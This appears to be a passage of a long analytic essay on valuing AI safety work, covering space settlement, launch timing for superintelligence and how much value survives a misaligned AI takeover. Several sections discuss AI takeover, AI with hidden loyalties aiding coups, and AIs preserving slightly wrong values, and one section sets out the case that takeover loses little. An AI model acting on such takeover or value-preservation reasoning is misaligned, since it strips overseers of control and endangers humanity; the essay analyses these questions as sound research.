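In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that humanity would expand the way this model requires. Even a spacefaring population would have to be "quite aggressively focused on expansion" to set out in every direction at once and keep going for many centuries. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025) adds that settlers who have the technology still need a motive that outweighs the costs and risks.

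Armstrong and Sandberg answer part of this doubt. A civilisation can aim probes directly at distant targets instead of hopping from star to star for centuries. Two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star. Settlement also doesn't require everyone to agree. Once launches take few resources, a religious group, a club of space enthusiasts or some utilitarians could begin by themselves, and a government might launch first to stop them.

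But a civilisation could send probes everywhere without creating people everywhere. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves describe one that has no wish to use the universe but fills it with "police probes" to prevent anyone else from using it. It would reach every star and add nothing to V[W]. Thorstad's doubts about population growth also apply to the people at each new star, unless most settlers are digital minds.

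Settlements may also die out. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes models in which settlements last a limited time and launch new probes slowly, leaving clusters of inhabited worlds separated by large empty regions.

One way to allow for all this is to multiply the settlement value by the share of stars that people end up settling. If that share is one in a thousand, the 41,000v in the table falls to 41v, and Tarsney's threshold falls from 0.000135 to about 0.000024 a year. Lowering q from 0.0001 to 0.00001 would more than make up for this correction.

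Replacing the 300 million people per star with Bostrom's 10²⁵ digital minds raises the settlement value by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. Bostrom's figure requires a Dyson swarm around each star. According to *Dust to Dust* (2026), a dense, unguided swarm would soon grind itself to dust, because fragments from one collision cause more collisions. *Ground to Dust* (2025) suggests that robots could maintain a swarm, but they would need propellant and would have to keep working for millions of years. An estimate that uses 10²⁵ minds per star therefore has to assume that the swarm is maintained continuously for the whole period in which those minds are counted.

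Cubic growth must eventually stop too. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers reach the edge of the region that Tarsney treats as the Milky Way after 1.3 million years, and beyond it stars are thousands of times sparser. His results for q around 10⁻⁸ and below are probably about ten times too high, because his density figure implies that the Virgo Supercluster contains 2,000 trillion stars, while he says it contains 200 trillion.

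The expansion of the universe limits how far humanity can settle, because it carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could reach at most about 10 billion galaxies, each with about 100 billion stars. At 300 million people per star, those galaxies could support 3 × 10²⁹ people. Reaching most of them would take 30 billion years, so this limit hardly affects an expected-value estimate unless the yearly extinction risk is well below one in a billion. At a risk of 0.1% a century, humanity would almost certainly die out before filling even the Milky Way.

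### If someone else would settle instead

If humanity died out, other civilisations might use some of the stars it would have settled. The calculation so far leaves this out. Let A be the share of the resources humanity would have used that others would use instead, and suppose that they would use them equally well. Extinction then loses only 1 − A of the settlement value. If A is 75%, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it would be in an otherwise empty universe, not counting the lives saved on Earth.

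In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell think that if only *Homo sapiens* died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. They give roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. If the first probability is 60%, and every successor on Earth would go on to settle space, the chance that someone else would settle our part of the universe is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. A would be lower than 80% if the newcomers reached fewer stars than humans would, or created less value with them.

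These odds are guesses. Tarsney cites an analysis in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. We have seen no sign of aliens, which is some evidence that they are rare. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies, but nobody has found any. If that is because nobody launched them, A is probably small for aliens. But Armstrong and Sandberg also note that probes could easily hide, so aliens might already be nearby.

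The effect of A depends on how long humanity would have occupied other star systems. Suppose a new intelligent species would take 100 million years to evolve on Earth. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a century, humanity would almost certainly have died out long before then, even if it survived this century. The new species would find those systems unoccupied either way, so its settling them would replace almost none of the value lost if humanity went extinct this century.

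Tarsney's model shows the same pattern, because it counts replacement as a nullifying event. If catastrophes happen at a rate of 0.00001 a year, adding one replacement every 100 million years reduces the settlement value by about 0.4%. One replacement every million years, the highest rate he considers plausible, reduces it by about a third. An A of 75% therefore suits estimates in which humanity's settlements would last long enough for others to arrive. A much smaller reduction usually suits estimates that use a post-transition risk of 0.1% a century.

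### Why an AI takeover is different

The discount for replacement applies to a pandemic that kills every human and leaves other species alive, but not to a misaligned AI that kills or disempowers humanity and then settles space itself. Such an AI could prevent a new civilisation from arising on Earth and take stars that aliens would otherwise have used.

Let S now stand for the value of the stars that humanity would settle, and suppose that whatever an AI builds there is worth nothing. If humanity survives, the stars are worth S. If a pandemic kills everyone, others use a share A of the stars, which are then worth AS. If an expanding AI takes all of them, they are worth nothing. Preventing the pandemic is therefore worth (1 − A)S, and preventing the takeover is worth S. With A at 75%, removing a percentage point of takeover risk is worth four times as much as removing a percentage point of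 pandemic risk.

For this reason, MacAskill and Trammell distinguish a world in which such an AI takes over from one in which Earth produces no civilisation. The takeover leaves the universe worse off if the AI displaces aliens who would have made good use of the stars.

Some AI catastrophes would still leave room for others. An AI might be able to kill everyone before it could maintain its own power stations and chip factories, or might have no interest in leaving the Earth. If e is the chance that the AI expands and shuts everyone else out, and others could otherwise still use the share A, preventing the catastrophe is worth

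**[1 − (1 − e)A] × S**

If A is 75% and e is 50%, this is 0.625S. Anyone who expects others to settle the stars therefore has to consider both how likely the AI is to win and what it would do afterward.

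## What the future looks like if AI safety fails or AI is delayed

Growth makes safety work more valuable only if it would happen after success but not after failure. An estimate therefore needs to subtract the value of the future given failure from its value given success. Most of the estimates so far set the value given failure at zero, as if nothing happened afterward. But a misaligned AI could build the factories, run the digital minds and settle the stars itself, and a world that postponed AI could have the same growth later.

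Let φ be the value of failure as a fraction of the value of success. If a programme raises the chance of success by δ, and the future given success is worth V_s, the programme is worth

**δ × V_s × (1 − φ)**

With M = 1,000 and a post-transition risk of 0.1% a century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% was worth 20,000v. If the whole cut comes from preventing an AI takeover, and a takeover future is worth 30% as much as a successful one (φ = 30%), the cut is worth 70% of that, or 14,000v. If φ is 90%, it is worth 2,000v.

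### Extinction with no successor

Terrorists might use AI to design a pandemic that kills everyone, or an AI might kill everyone before it could keep its own power stations running. No person or AI would then be left to run the economy. φ is zero in these cases, apart from anything that other species or aliens might build later, so the earlier figures need no discount.

All of the lost growth counts in these cases, even when valuing programmes unrelated to alignment. Screening DNA orders could save a world that would later have explosive growth, so a high M raises the value of preventing pandemics as much as the value of preventing AI from killing everyone. If takeover futures are worth 30% as much as success and nobody would replace humanity after a pandemic, reducing the risk of such a pandemic by one percentage point is worth more than reducing takeover risk by the same amount.

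### Takeover by an AI that keeps growing

In models of explosive growth, the machines don't have to serve humans, so a misaligned AI that controlled the factories might produce as much as an aligned one. On the total view, though, output matters only if some mind benefits from it.

In the earlier example with M = 51, digital minds supplied about 1,000v of the 1,020v gained by cutting risk from 20% to 18%. That assumed failure would leave no digital minds. If an AI takes over and kills all the humans, the result depends on what it runs instead:

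| Minds in the takeover future | φ | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| None with experiences | 0 | 1,020v |
| Digital minds with 31% of the total welfare of those in a success | 30% | 710v |
| The same digital minds as in a success | 98% | 20v |
| Digital minds with twice that welfare | 196% | −980v |
| Digital minds whose lives are as bad as those in a success are good | −98% | 2,020v |

φ should be the average value of failure divided by the average value of success. Averaging φ itself over uncertain cases can give a badly wrong answer. For example, the M of 51 already includes a 90% chance that digital minds have no experiences. If a takeover future would be worthless in that case, but the AI would run the same minds as a successful future, averaging φ gives 10%. The correct φ is 98%, because the takeover future is valuable when digital minds do have experiences, and that case supplies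 nearly all the value of success.

#### The case that little would be lost

Some utilitarians argue that alignment work is roughly neutral on the total view, or that nobody can tell whether it helps. Alignment makes AI systems want what humans want, but the total view gives human wants no special weight. If an AI has experiences, its satisfaction counts as much as a person's, even if it comes from making paperclips, which is arguably no less worthy a desire than wanting a luxury watch.

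Supporters of this argument think misaligned AIs would probably have experiences. Octopuses and humans seem to have evolved consciousness separately, since their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Many theories also tie consciousness to ways of processing information that computers could share with animals.

If humans kept control, they might do little to increase total welfare and might spend most of the new wealth on themselves. Few people are utilitarians. Most would rather preserve wild habitats than fill them with happy beings, and many choose small families and high incomes. Whether humans' AI workers had experiences might then depend on which designs were cheapest to run, as it would under a misaligned AI.

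#### Why a takeover could still lose most of the value

One reply is that people who set out to create good lives could produce far more welfare than an economy produces as a by-product. Suppose humans keep control and use 1% of their computing power to create the best lives possible. If each unit of that computing power yields a thousand times as much welfare as a unit used for ordinary work, the 1% produces about ten times as much welfare as everything else. A takeover future with only the ordinary work would have a φ of about 9%.

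This reply assumes that humans are more likely than a misaligned AI to create such lives. Some humans already want to, whereas nobody knows what a misaligned AI would want. Suppose there are a million possible values, humanity divides its resources equally among a thousand of them, and a misaligned AI's values are a random sample from the million. Each of the thousand human values then receives a thousandth of the resources if humans keep control, but only a millionth in expectation if the AI takes control.

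Defenders of the neutral view answer that concern for welfare may be a simple idea that many kinds of mind would reach. They add that human values change too, and give the example that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. Both points have some merit, but future humans will share our biology and much of our culture, so their values will probably stay closer to ours than an AI's would.

AI systems might also lack pleasure and pain. Animals feel both as they act, and they learn from these feelings. In the main method of training AI, a separate procedure uses the reward to adjust the network. The network never receives the reward as an input, so it may have no use for feelings. If AI workers do have feelings, fear and stress might be as useful to them as to animals, so φ could be negative.

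A takeover is also evidence about the AI's values. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* predicts that future AI systems will meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, partly because current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people are. But an AI that seizes power is probably much worse than the average AI. Possible AI values also vary more than human ones, so, as the paper acknowledges, learning that an AI has taken over should lower our expectations more than learning that a human has.

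These replies make a φ well below 100% more plausible than a φ near 100%. For example, if takeover has a 50% chance of preserving nothing, a 40% chance of preserving half the value and a 10% chance of preserving all of it, then φ is 30%, assuming the value of success is the same in each case. Those probabilities are guesses, but moving φ between 0 and 50% changes the estimate by at most a factor of two, much less than changing the growth multiple can.

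A takeover that preserves 30% of the value of success might not count as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell, writing for Forethought, think that on many views a misaligned takeover is very unlikely to have zero value. They define "near zero" as within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future scores 100%. If success scores 10%, as in one of their examples, a takeover worth 30% of that scores 3%, which is thirty times the cut-off. Anyone using a published probability of existential catastrophe should check whether it includes takeovers like this.

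### When growth comes later

Slowing AI down could make it safer, and would delay growth rather than prevent it. Bostrom (2003) calculated that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses the potential for about 10²⁹ digital lives, or more than ten trillion biological ones. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of decades loses a tiny share of what they could support. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

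The growth multiple, M, has almost no effect on how the loss from a catastrophe compares with the loss from delay. If M is a thousand times higher, a catastrophe destroys a thousand times as much value, but each year of delay also loses a thousand times as much. M therefore affects how much to spend on safety far more than how long to delay AI for the sake of safety.

The 10-million-year figure applies only if waiting is safe. Suppose a delay raises the chance of a successful transition from 80% to 82%. With a billion-year future and no other risks, a delay of up to 24 million years would be worthwhile. If other existential risks total 10% a century during the delay, the limit falls to 23 years.

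*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across the full range of intellectual work. The best time is when the annual percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch falls to the level of the annual risk from other sources. If AI risk falls by 5% a year and other risks are 10% a century, that happens when AI risk reaches about 2%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

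*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies when an AI lab should pause development. A month's pause is worthwhile if the research done in that month reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk the world faces during the pause. The simplest version of this analysis assumes that the lab then resumes at its old pace. But growing supplies of computing power could let it move faster after the pause, so the later stages might be more dangerous than this version implies.

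### What delay costs people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what timing would be best for people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful launch might bring treatments for ageing and most diseases.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, about 0.07% a year, and would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

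(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The limit is 97.1%. If life afterwards is also twice as good, roughly what a thousandfold rise in consumption achieved under log utility, the limit rises only to 98.6%. Longer lives account for most of the result. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 33.3%, or 66.7% if life is also twice as good.

The 1,400-year figure also depends on existential risk after the transition. If that risk remained at 20% a century, people would live for about 340 more years on average, and the limit would fall to 88%.

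Bostrom's assumptions raise the value of safety work that causes no delay. Eight billion lives of 1,400 years are worth 14v, compared with 0.4v for 40-year lives, so cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is worth 0.28v for people alive now, instead of 0.008v. The $1 billion alignment programme would cost about $9 for each life-year they gain, instead of $310.

#### How long they should wait

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models allow people to wait while safety improves. In the simplest of them, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

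(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach this point, but not the point itself. The table compares it with the total view, using Binder's rule and other existential risks of 10% a century:

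| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk at launch, for people alive now | Risk at launch, on the total view |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 32% | 2% |
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.15% |

If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launching AI is about nine years for people alive now and about 37 years on the total view, which also counts future people. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch for people alive now, because fast progress soon makes AI safe and slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper reports a wait of 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4, so the published figure needs correcting.

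The 2.5% death rate makes short waits look worse than they are. It would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The model's rate is higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people will die in old age. With a death rate of 0.8% and safety improving by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6%, not 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes about a decade, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 82% would justify a delay of about three and a half years.

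More elaborate versions discount future years, make life after the launch better, or give each extra year of a long life less weight. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for a starting risk of 50%:

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Launch at once | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good afterwards | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
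| The same, with extra years counting for less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

If life after the launch were a thousand times better than today's, the waits would be only slightly shorter than with a modest improvement. Once that life is good enough, the chance of reaching it matters most, so on this view too, very large growth multiples have little effect.

Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to speed up their work. Risk should therefore fall quickly in the first months. In his models, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years at that stage, and sometimes to move faster before it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests help further, because people can launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails.

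The best launch date also differs between people. Someone old or seriously ill has more to lose from waiting than a healthy 20-year-old, and giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would make much longer waits worthwhile.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It leaves out future generations and digital minds, and it assumes a single decision-maker can set the launch date. A real pause could move work to less careful developers, push it into secret military projects, or become permanent. In a reply to comments on the paper, he adds that he doesn't endorse the focus on existing people as a complete view, but considers it one part of a more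 plausible position.

Critics doubt that readers will keep this in mind. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The researcher Jan Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Given his position, the worry about influential readers seems fair, although his summary also mentions that slowing down near the end might make sense.

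Kulveit and Häggström also raise ethical objections. Kulveit points out that existing people want things that life expectancy doesn't measure, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours speed. He left people's wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

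The model also leaves out how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the chance of doom can stand for the expected share of people who die. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has reason to think the first is worse, because it would probably leave none. A rise in average life expectancy is therefore not enough to make a launch acceptable, even for people who care mainly about those alive today.

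For someone who gives weight to both existing people and future generations, the growth assumption also affects how long to wait. With M = 1,000 and a post-transition risk of 0.1%, a successful future is worth about a million v, compared with 14v for people alive now. The interests of existing people would determine the timing only if future life-years counted for less than about a 70,000th as much as present ones. With no growth and a 20% risk in every century, people alive now would live most of the remaining life-years, so their interest in a shorter wait would matter much more.

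## Whether AI safety work also improves the futures that survive

Nearly all the estimates so far, including those from the Simple Model and the Rethink Priorities model, include only the effect of safety work on survival. But safety work could also make the future better or worse if humanity survives. For example, a method for making AI obedient affects who holds power after the transition as well as whether anyone survives it.

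Let S now stand for the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Let F stand for the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the best future it could realistically reach. The future as a whole is worth S × F. If a programme makes small changes to both, ΔS and ΔF, the future gains about

**F·ΔS + S·ΔF**

F·ΔS is the survival effect and S·ΔF is the trajectory effect. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. A programme that raises S by one percentage point has a survival effect of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 of the value of the best feasible future. Its total value depends on what it does to F:

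| Change in F | Survival effect | Trajectory effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Up 0.5 points | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Down 0.125 points | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0 |
| Down 0.5 points | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.003 |

Nobody could measure a fall in F from 10% to 9.875%, but it would cancel the whole benefit of the extra point of survival.

A higher growth multiple doesn't change these proportions, because it multiplies both effects. With M = 1,000 and a post-transition risk of 0.1%, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 20,000v. If the same programme also made every later century 1% better, it would be worth about 8,000v more. If it instead made every later century 2.4% worse, the loss would cancel the gain from reducing the risk.

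### How much room there is for improvement

MacAskill and Trammell set out the S and F model in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement to the Forethought essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of an estimator's expectations, so the estimator sees only a one in 10,000 chance of anything better. They count humanity as surviving if nothing by 2100 has essentially guaranteed a future of near-zero value. They also define F on the assumption that civilisation survives later dangers, and they treat the chance of this as something nobody can affect now.

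With S at 80% and F at 10%, raising F by one percentage point adds eight times as much value as raising S by one point. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in the gap between each factor and 100%. Removing all existential risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising F to 100% would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all existential risk.

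Both ratios depend heavily on the starting values:

| S | F | One point of F, relative to one point of S | A 1% cut in the shortfall of F, relative to a 1% cut in the shortfall of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the lower rows and put the difference in scale at around a hundredfold. The ratios show how much room there is for improvement, but a funder also needs to know how much a given amount of money would change S or F. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on F is 10–100 times more neglected than work on S and 10–100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. Multiplied together, their guesses would favour work on F by about a hundred to one, but they claim only that it is of at least comparable priority. This caution seems right, because MacAskill considers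 low tractability the strongest objection to the case for work on F.

A low F also depends on a demanding view of how good the future could be. At the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion that Toby Tremlett organised in 2025, MacAskill described a large, free and very happy society that has ended war and restored the Earth's environment. It never leaves the Solar System and ends in five billion years. If value rises in proportion to the number of happy people, this society achieves almost none of the possible value, because humanity could reach about 10²² stars.

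MacAskill finds that verdict hard to believe. If value has an upper limit, he thinks this society would be more than halfway to it. F could then be far above 10%, and preventing catastrophe would matter more than improving what follows. Someone who doubts that digital minds matter, or that anyone will settle other stars, should probably also use a higher F, since these doubts lower the estimated value of the best feasible future.

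### Which worlds need rescuing

A world that needs rescuing from catastrophe may be badly run in other ways too. In MacAskill and Trammell's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F averages 10% across the two cases. But 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so if a programme prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The expected F after a successful rescue is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, which makes survival worth only about a fifth as much as it would be with F at 10%.

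The discount is slightly larger than that if F means, as usual, value given survival. The well-run world survives more often, so F is about 12% in this example.

The discount assumes that the programme removes the same fraction of the risk in both worlds. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk raises the chance of survival by 3.8 percentage points in the badly run world and 0.2 points in the well-run one. If it instead cut the risk by two percentage points in each world, the average F of the futures it saved would be 10% and there would be no discount. A technical method that works only if companies use it carefully might even help more in the well-run world.

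Safety work may also tend to save futures that are better than average. If a given amount of computing power can support much more intelligence than people now expect, AI will probably advance faster and be more dangerous, but the same computing power could also create more value. Jones makes a similar point about AI and living standards. In the earlier example, accounting for it made safety work worth 50% more than when risk and value were averaged separately. MacAskill and Trammell think the discount for badly run worlds is the stronger consideration, though they call this debatable. An estimator can include both considerations by giving each scenario its own risk and value, and averaging only at the end.

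### How safety work could change the future

#### The values of AI systems

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill compares three approaches to AI safety. Value alignment makes AI want to do good. Corrigibility makes it willing to let people correct it. Control stops it from doing harm even if it tries to. All three can raise S, but under corrigibility and control, the quality of the future depends largely on whoever gives the AI its orders.

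Value alignment could raise F because leaders will probably rely on AI advice during the transition. An AI of good character might push back against a selfish plan that a merely obedient AI would help carry out. Good values would also help if AI took over anyway, because an AI that cared a little about people might leave them the Earth and use only resources outside the Solar System.

This second benefit could be large. Suppose takeover has a 20% chance and a successful future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. If better values raised the worth of a takeover future from 30% to 40% of a success, expected value would rise by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.002 of the value of the best feasible future. Cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point, with a takeover future still worth 30% of a success, would add only 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.0007.

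But an AI that acts on its own moral judgement may be harder to correct if that judgement is bad. MacAskill wants AI to be uncertain about morality and motivated to work out what is right, because an AI with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them, while one that reasons slightly wrongly might correct its own reasoning. He expects companies to prefer models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial, and he accepts that fear of losing control strengthens the case for such models. If S is 80% and F is 10%, lowering S by one percentage point to get better AI values would be worthwhile only if F rose by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

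#### Who controls the AI

Obedient AI could help a small group take power and keep it. MacAskill summarises several ways this might happen from *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, or have loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group might also have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

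The clearest way successful safety research could lower F is by making a permanent dictatorship more likely. Suppose such a regime would turn a future worth 10% of the best feasible one into a future worth 2%. Each percentage point increase in the chance of dictatorship would then lower F by 0.08 points. If a technique raised S by one point but made dictatorship about 1.5 points more likely, its benefits and harms would cancel. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, so a future under one might be worse than nothing. If that future were worth −10%, an increase of about 0.6 points in the chance of dictatorship would cancel the benefit.

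Some safety work reduces this danger. MacAskill suggests training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, testing it for hidden loyalties, and limiting what even senior executives can do with it. Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers. Methods for finding an AI's hidden goals could presumably help find hidden loyalties too, and would then raise both S and F.

Preventing AI disasters short of extinction could also raise F. A failed takeover attempt or an AI-assisted war, for example, might kill billions of people. MacAskill thinks the survivors would probably be less cooperative and trusting. He also thinks democracy might not recover, because he regards its present reach as partly due to luck.

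#### Time to think

Slowing AI progress would give people longer to decide how to share power, what rights AI should have and who may claim resources in space. As ways to slow it, MacAskill suggests mandatory safety tests for AI that helps develop AI, or international limits on how many chips and power stations countries build each year. New laws and institutions could also be set to expire unless governments renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later.

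A pause under a single unchecked authority could raise S but lower F. One country with a large lead could pause without being overtaken, but the lead might also let it dominate the world. MacAskill therefore favours dividing power within the leading country, or sharing the lead among a group of democracies or through a fully international project.

The timing of a pause could also affect F. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026, with Fin Moorhouse), one participant argued for pausing now, because the early transition offers one-time chances to improve AI's moral reasoning. The reply was that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI was capable enough to help with these problems. Bostrom also advised pausing late, but he wanted time to make the system safe, whereas this pause would help people decide what to do with it.

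#### The treatment of digital minds

Digital minds could make the trajectory effect much larger than the survival effect. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that there are a thousand digital minds for each human and a 10% chance that these minds have experiences. Suppose also that, if they do, there is a 70% chance that their lives are half as good as a human's and a 30% chance that they are bad to the same degree. Their average welfare is then 0.2 of a human's, and M is 1 + 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 21. Raising the chance of good lives to 71% would raise M to 22. If post-transition risk is 0.1% a century and S is 80%, this increase in M is worth about 800v, compared with about 210v for raising S by one percentage point.

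MacAskill expects companies to train AI not to ask for rights, so that they can keep owning it. If AI has experiences, this training would hide evidence of suffering and might make bad treatment normal. Another participant in the discussion with Moorhouse asked whether some alignment methods could harm future digital minds, and nobody knows the answer. In this example, a method that lowered the chance of good digital lives by just over a quarter of a percentage point would cancel a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival.

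Treating AIs better might also make people safer. An AI that can earn money or refuse distressing work has less to gain from taking over. But MacAskill warns that giving AI too many rights too early could increase the risk of losing control. If digital minds could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and could decide the future of society. Research on which systems have experiences, and what would make their lives go well, seems less likely to reduce S than granting broad rights now.

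### Whether the changes would last

A common objection is that extinction is permanent, whereas institutions and values keep changing, so that attempts to improve the far future will "wash out". To see how much this matters, suppose an improvement loses a fixed share, d, of its remaining effect each century. If every century is otherwise equally valuable, the trajectory effect keeps the following fraction of the value it would have if the improvement were permanent:

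**r_l / (r_l + d − r_l·d)**

| Effect lost each century, d | r_l = 20% | r_l = 1% | r_l = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nearly all | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 96% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 71% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 2% | 0.2% |

Washing out matters most in the long futures that make safety work look most valuable. An improvement that fades by 10% a century keeps most of its value if humanity can expect to last only a few more centuries, but disappears long before the end if humanity can expect to last a thousand centuries. In the first example of this section, the half-point rise in F was worth four times as much as the one-point rise in the chance of survival. At a post-transition risk of 0.1% a century, the rise in F has to fade by no more than about 0.3% a century to be worth at least as much as the rise in the chance of survival.

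Even a brief improvement can be worth having. If M = 1,000 and S = 80%, making a single century after the transition 1% better is worth 8v. Moorhouse says his priorities at Forethought rarely depend on believing in effects that last millions of years, because the same issues could matter enormously within our lifetimes.

#### The case for lock-in

MacAskill answers the wash-out objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He adopts a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some time if people were quite uncertain about its long-run form before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature doesn't have to stay the same forever. For example, which country builds superintelligence first might settle who shapes the next million years, even if the government then changes many times.

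AI could make institutions far more durable than any in history. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a dominant power could preserve a constitution. It would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, then give that AI authority over the police and army, which would also be AI systems. It would store copies of the original AI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution.

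Other technologies would remove other causes of change. A digital copy of a dictator might not die as human dictators do. People who design digital minds could choose those minds' values, which parents can't do for their children. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first may keep them forever. Rulers could also build up their control gradually, using ten secure years to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and in *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* he suggests that a short period of careful reflection could be used to secure a longer one in a similar way.

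He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and most of the technologies it relies on don't exist yet. The mechanisms are plausible enough to show that fading is not inevitable, but they give little indication of how likely lock-in is.

#### Reasons for doubt

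In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) suspects that even large effects usually disappear over centuries. AI might prevent the deaths of dictators, which have often brought down their regimes, but she notes that it would also speed up technological change, which has often upset the balance of power. The first to set out for other stars might not end up controlling them, because faster ships could overtake theirs.

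At the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought extinction this century was at least as likely as lock-in, while MacAskill thought lock-in was quite a bit more likely. Suppose a safety programme's improvement becomes permanent if lock-in happens and otherwise fades within a few centuries. If post-transition risk is low, the half-point rise in F is worth more than the one-point rise in the chance of survival when the chance of lock-in exceeds about 25%.

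However, safety work has a lasting effect through lock-in only if the lock-in preserves the improvement itself and the improvement would not have happened anyway. In a reply to Hutchinson, Vasco Grilo imagines that the European Union permanently bans cages for hens. A campaign for the ban might only have brought it forward by three to ten years, so the number of caged hens a million years from now would be the same without the campaign. Similarly, if a safety programme persuades companies to start testing for secret loyalties in 2027, and they would have started in 2029 without it, the programme has a lasting effect only if something irreversible happens in between.

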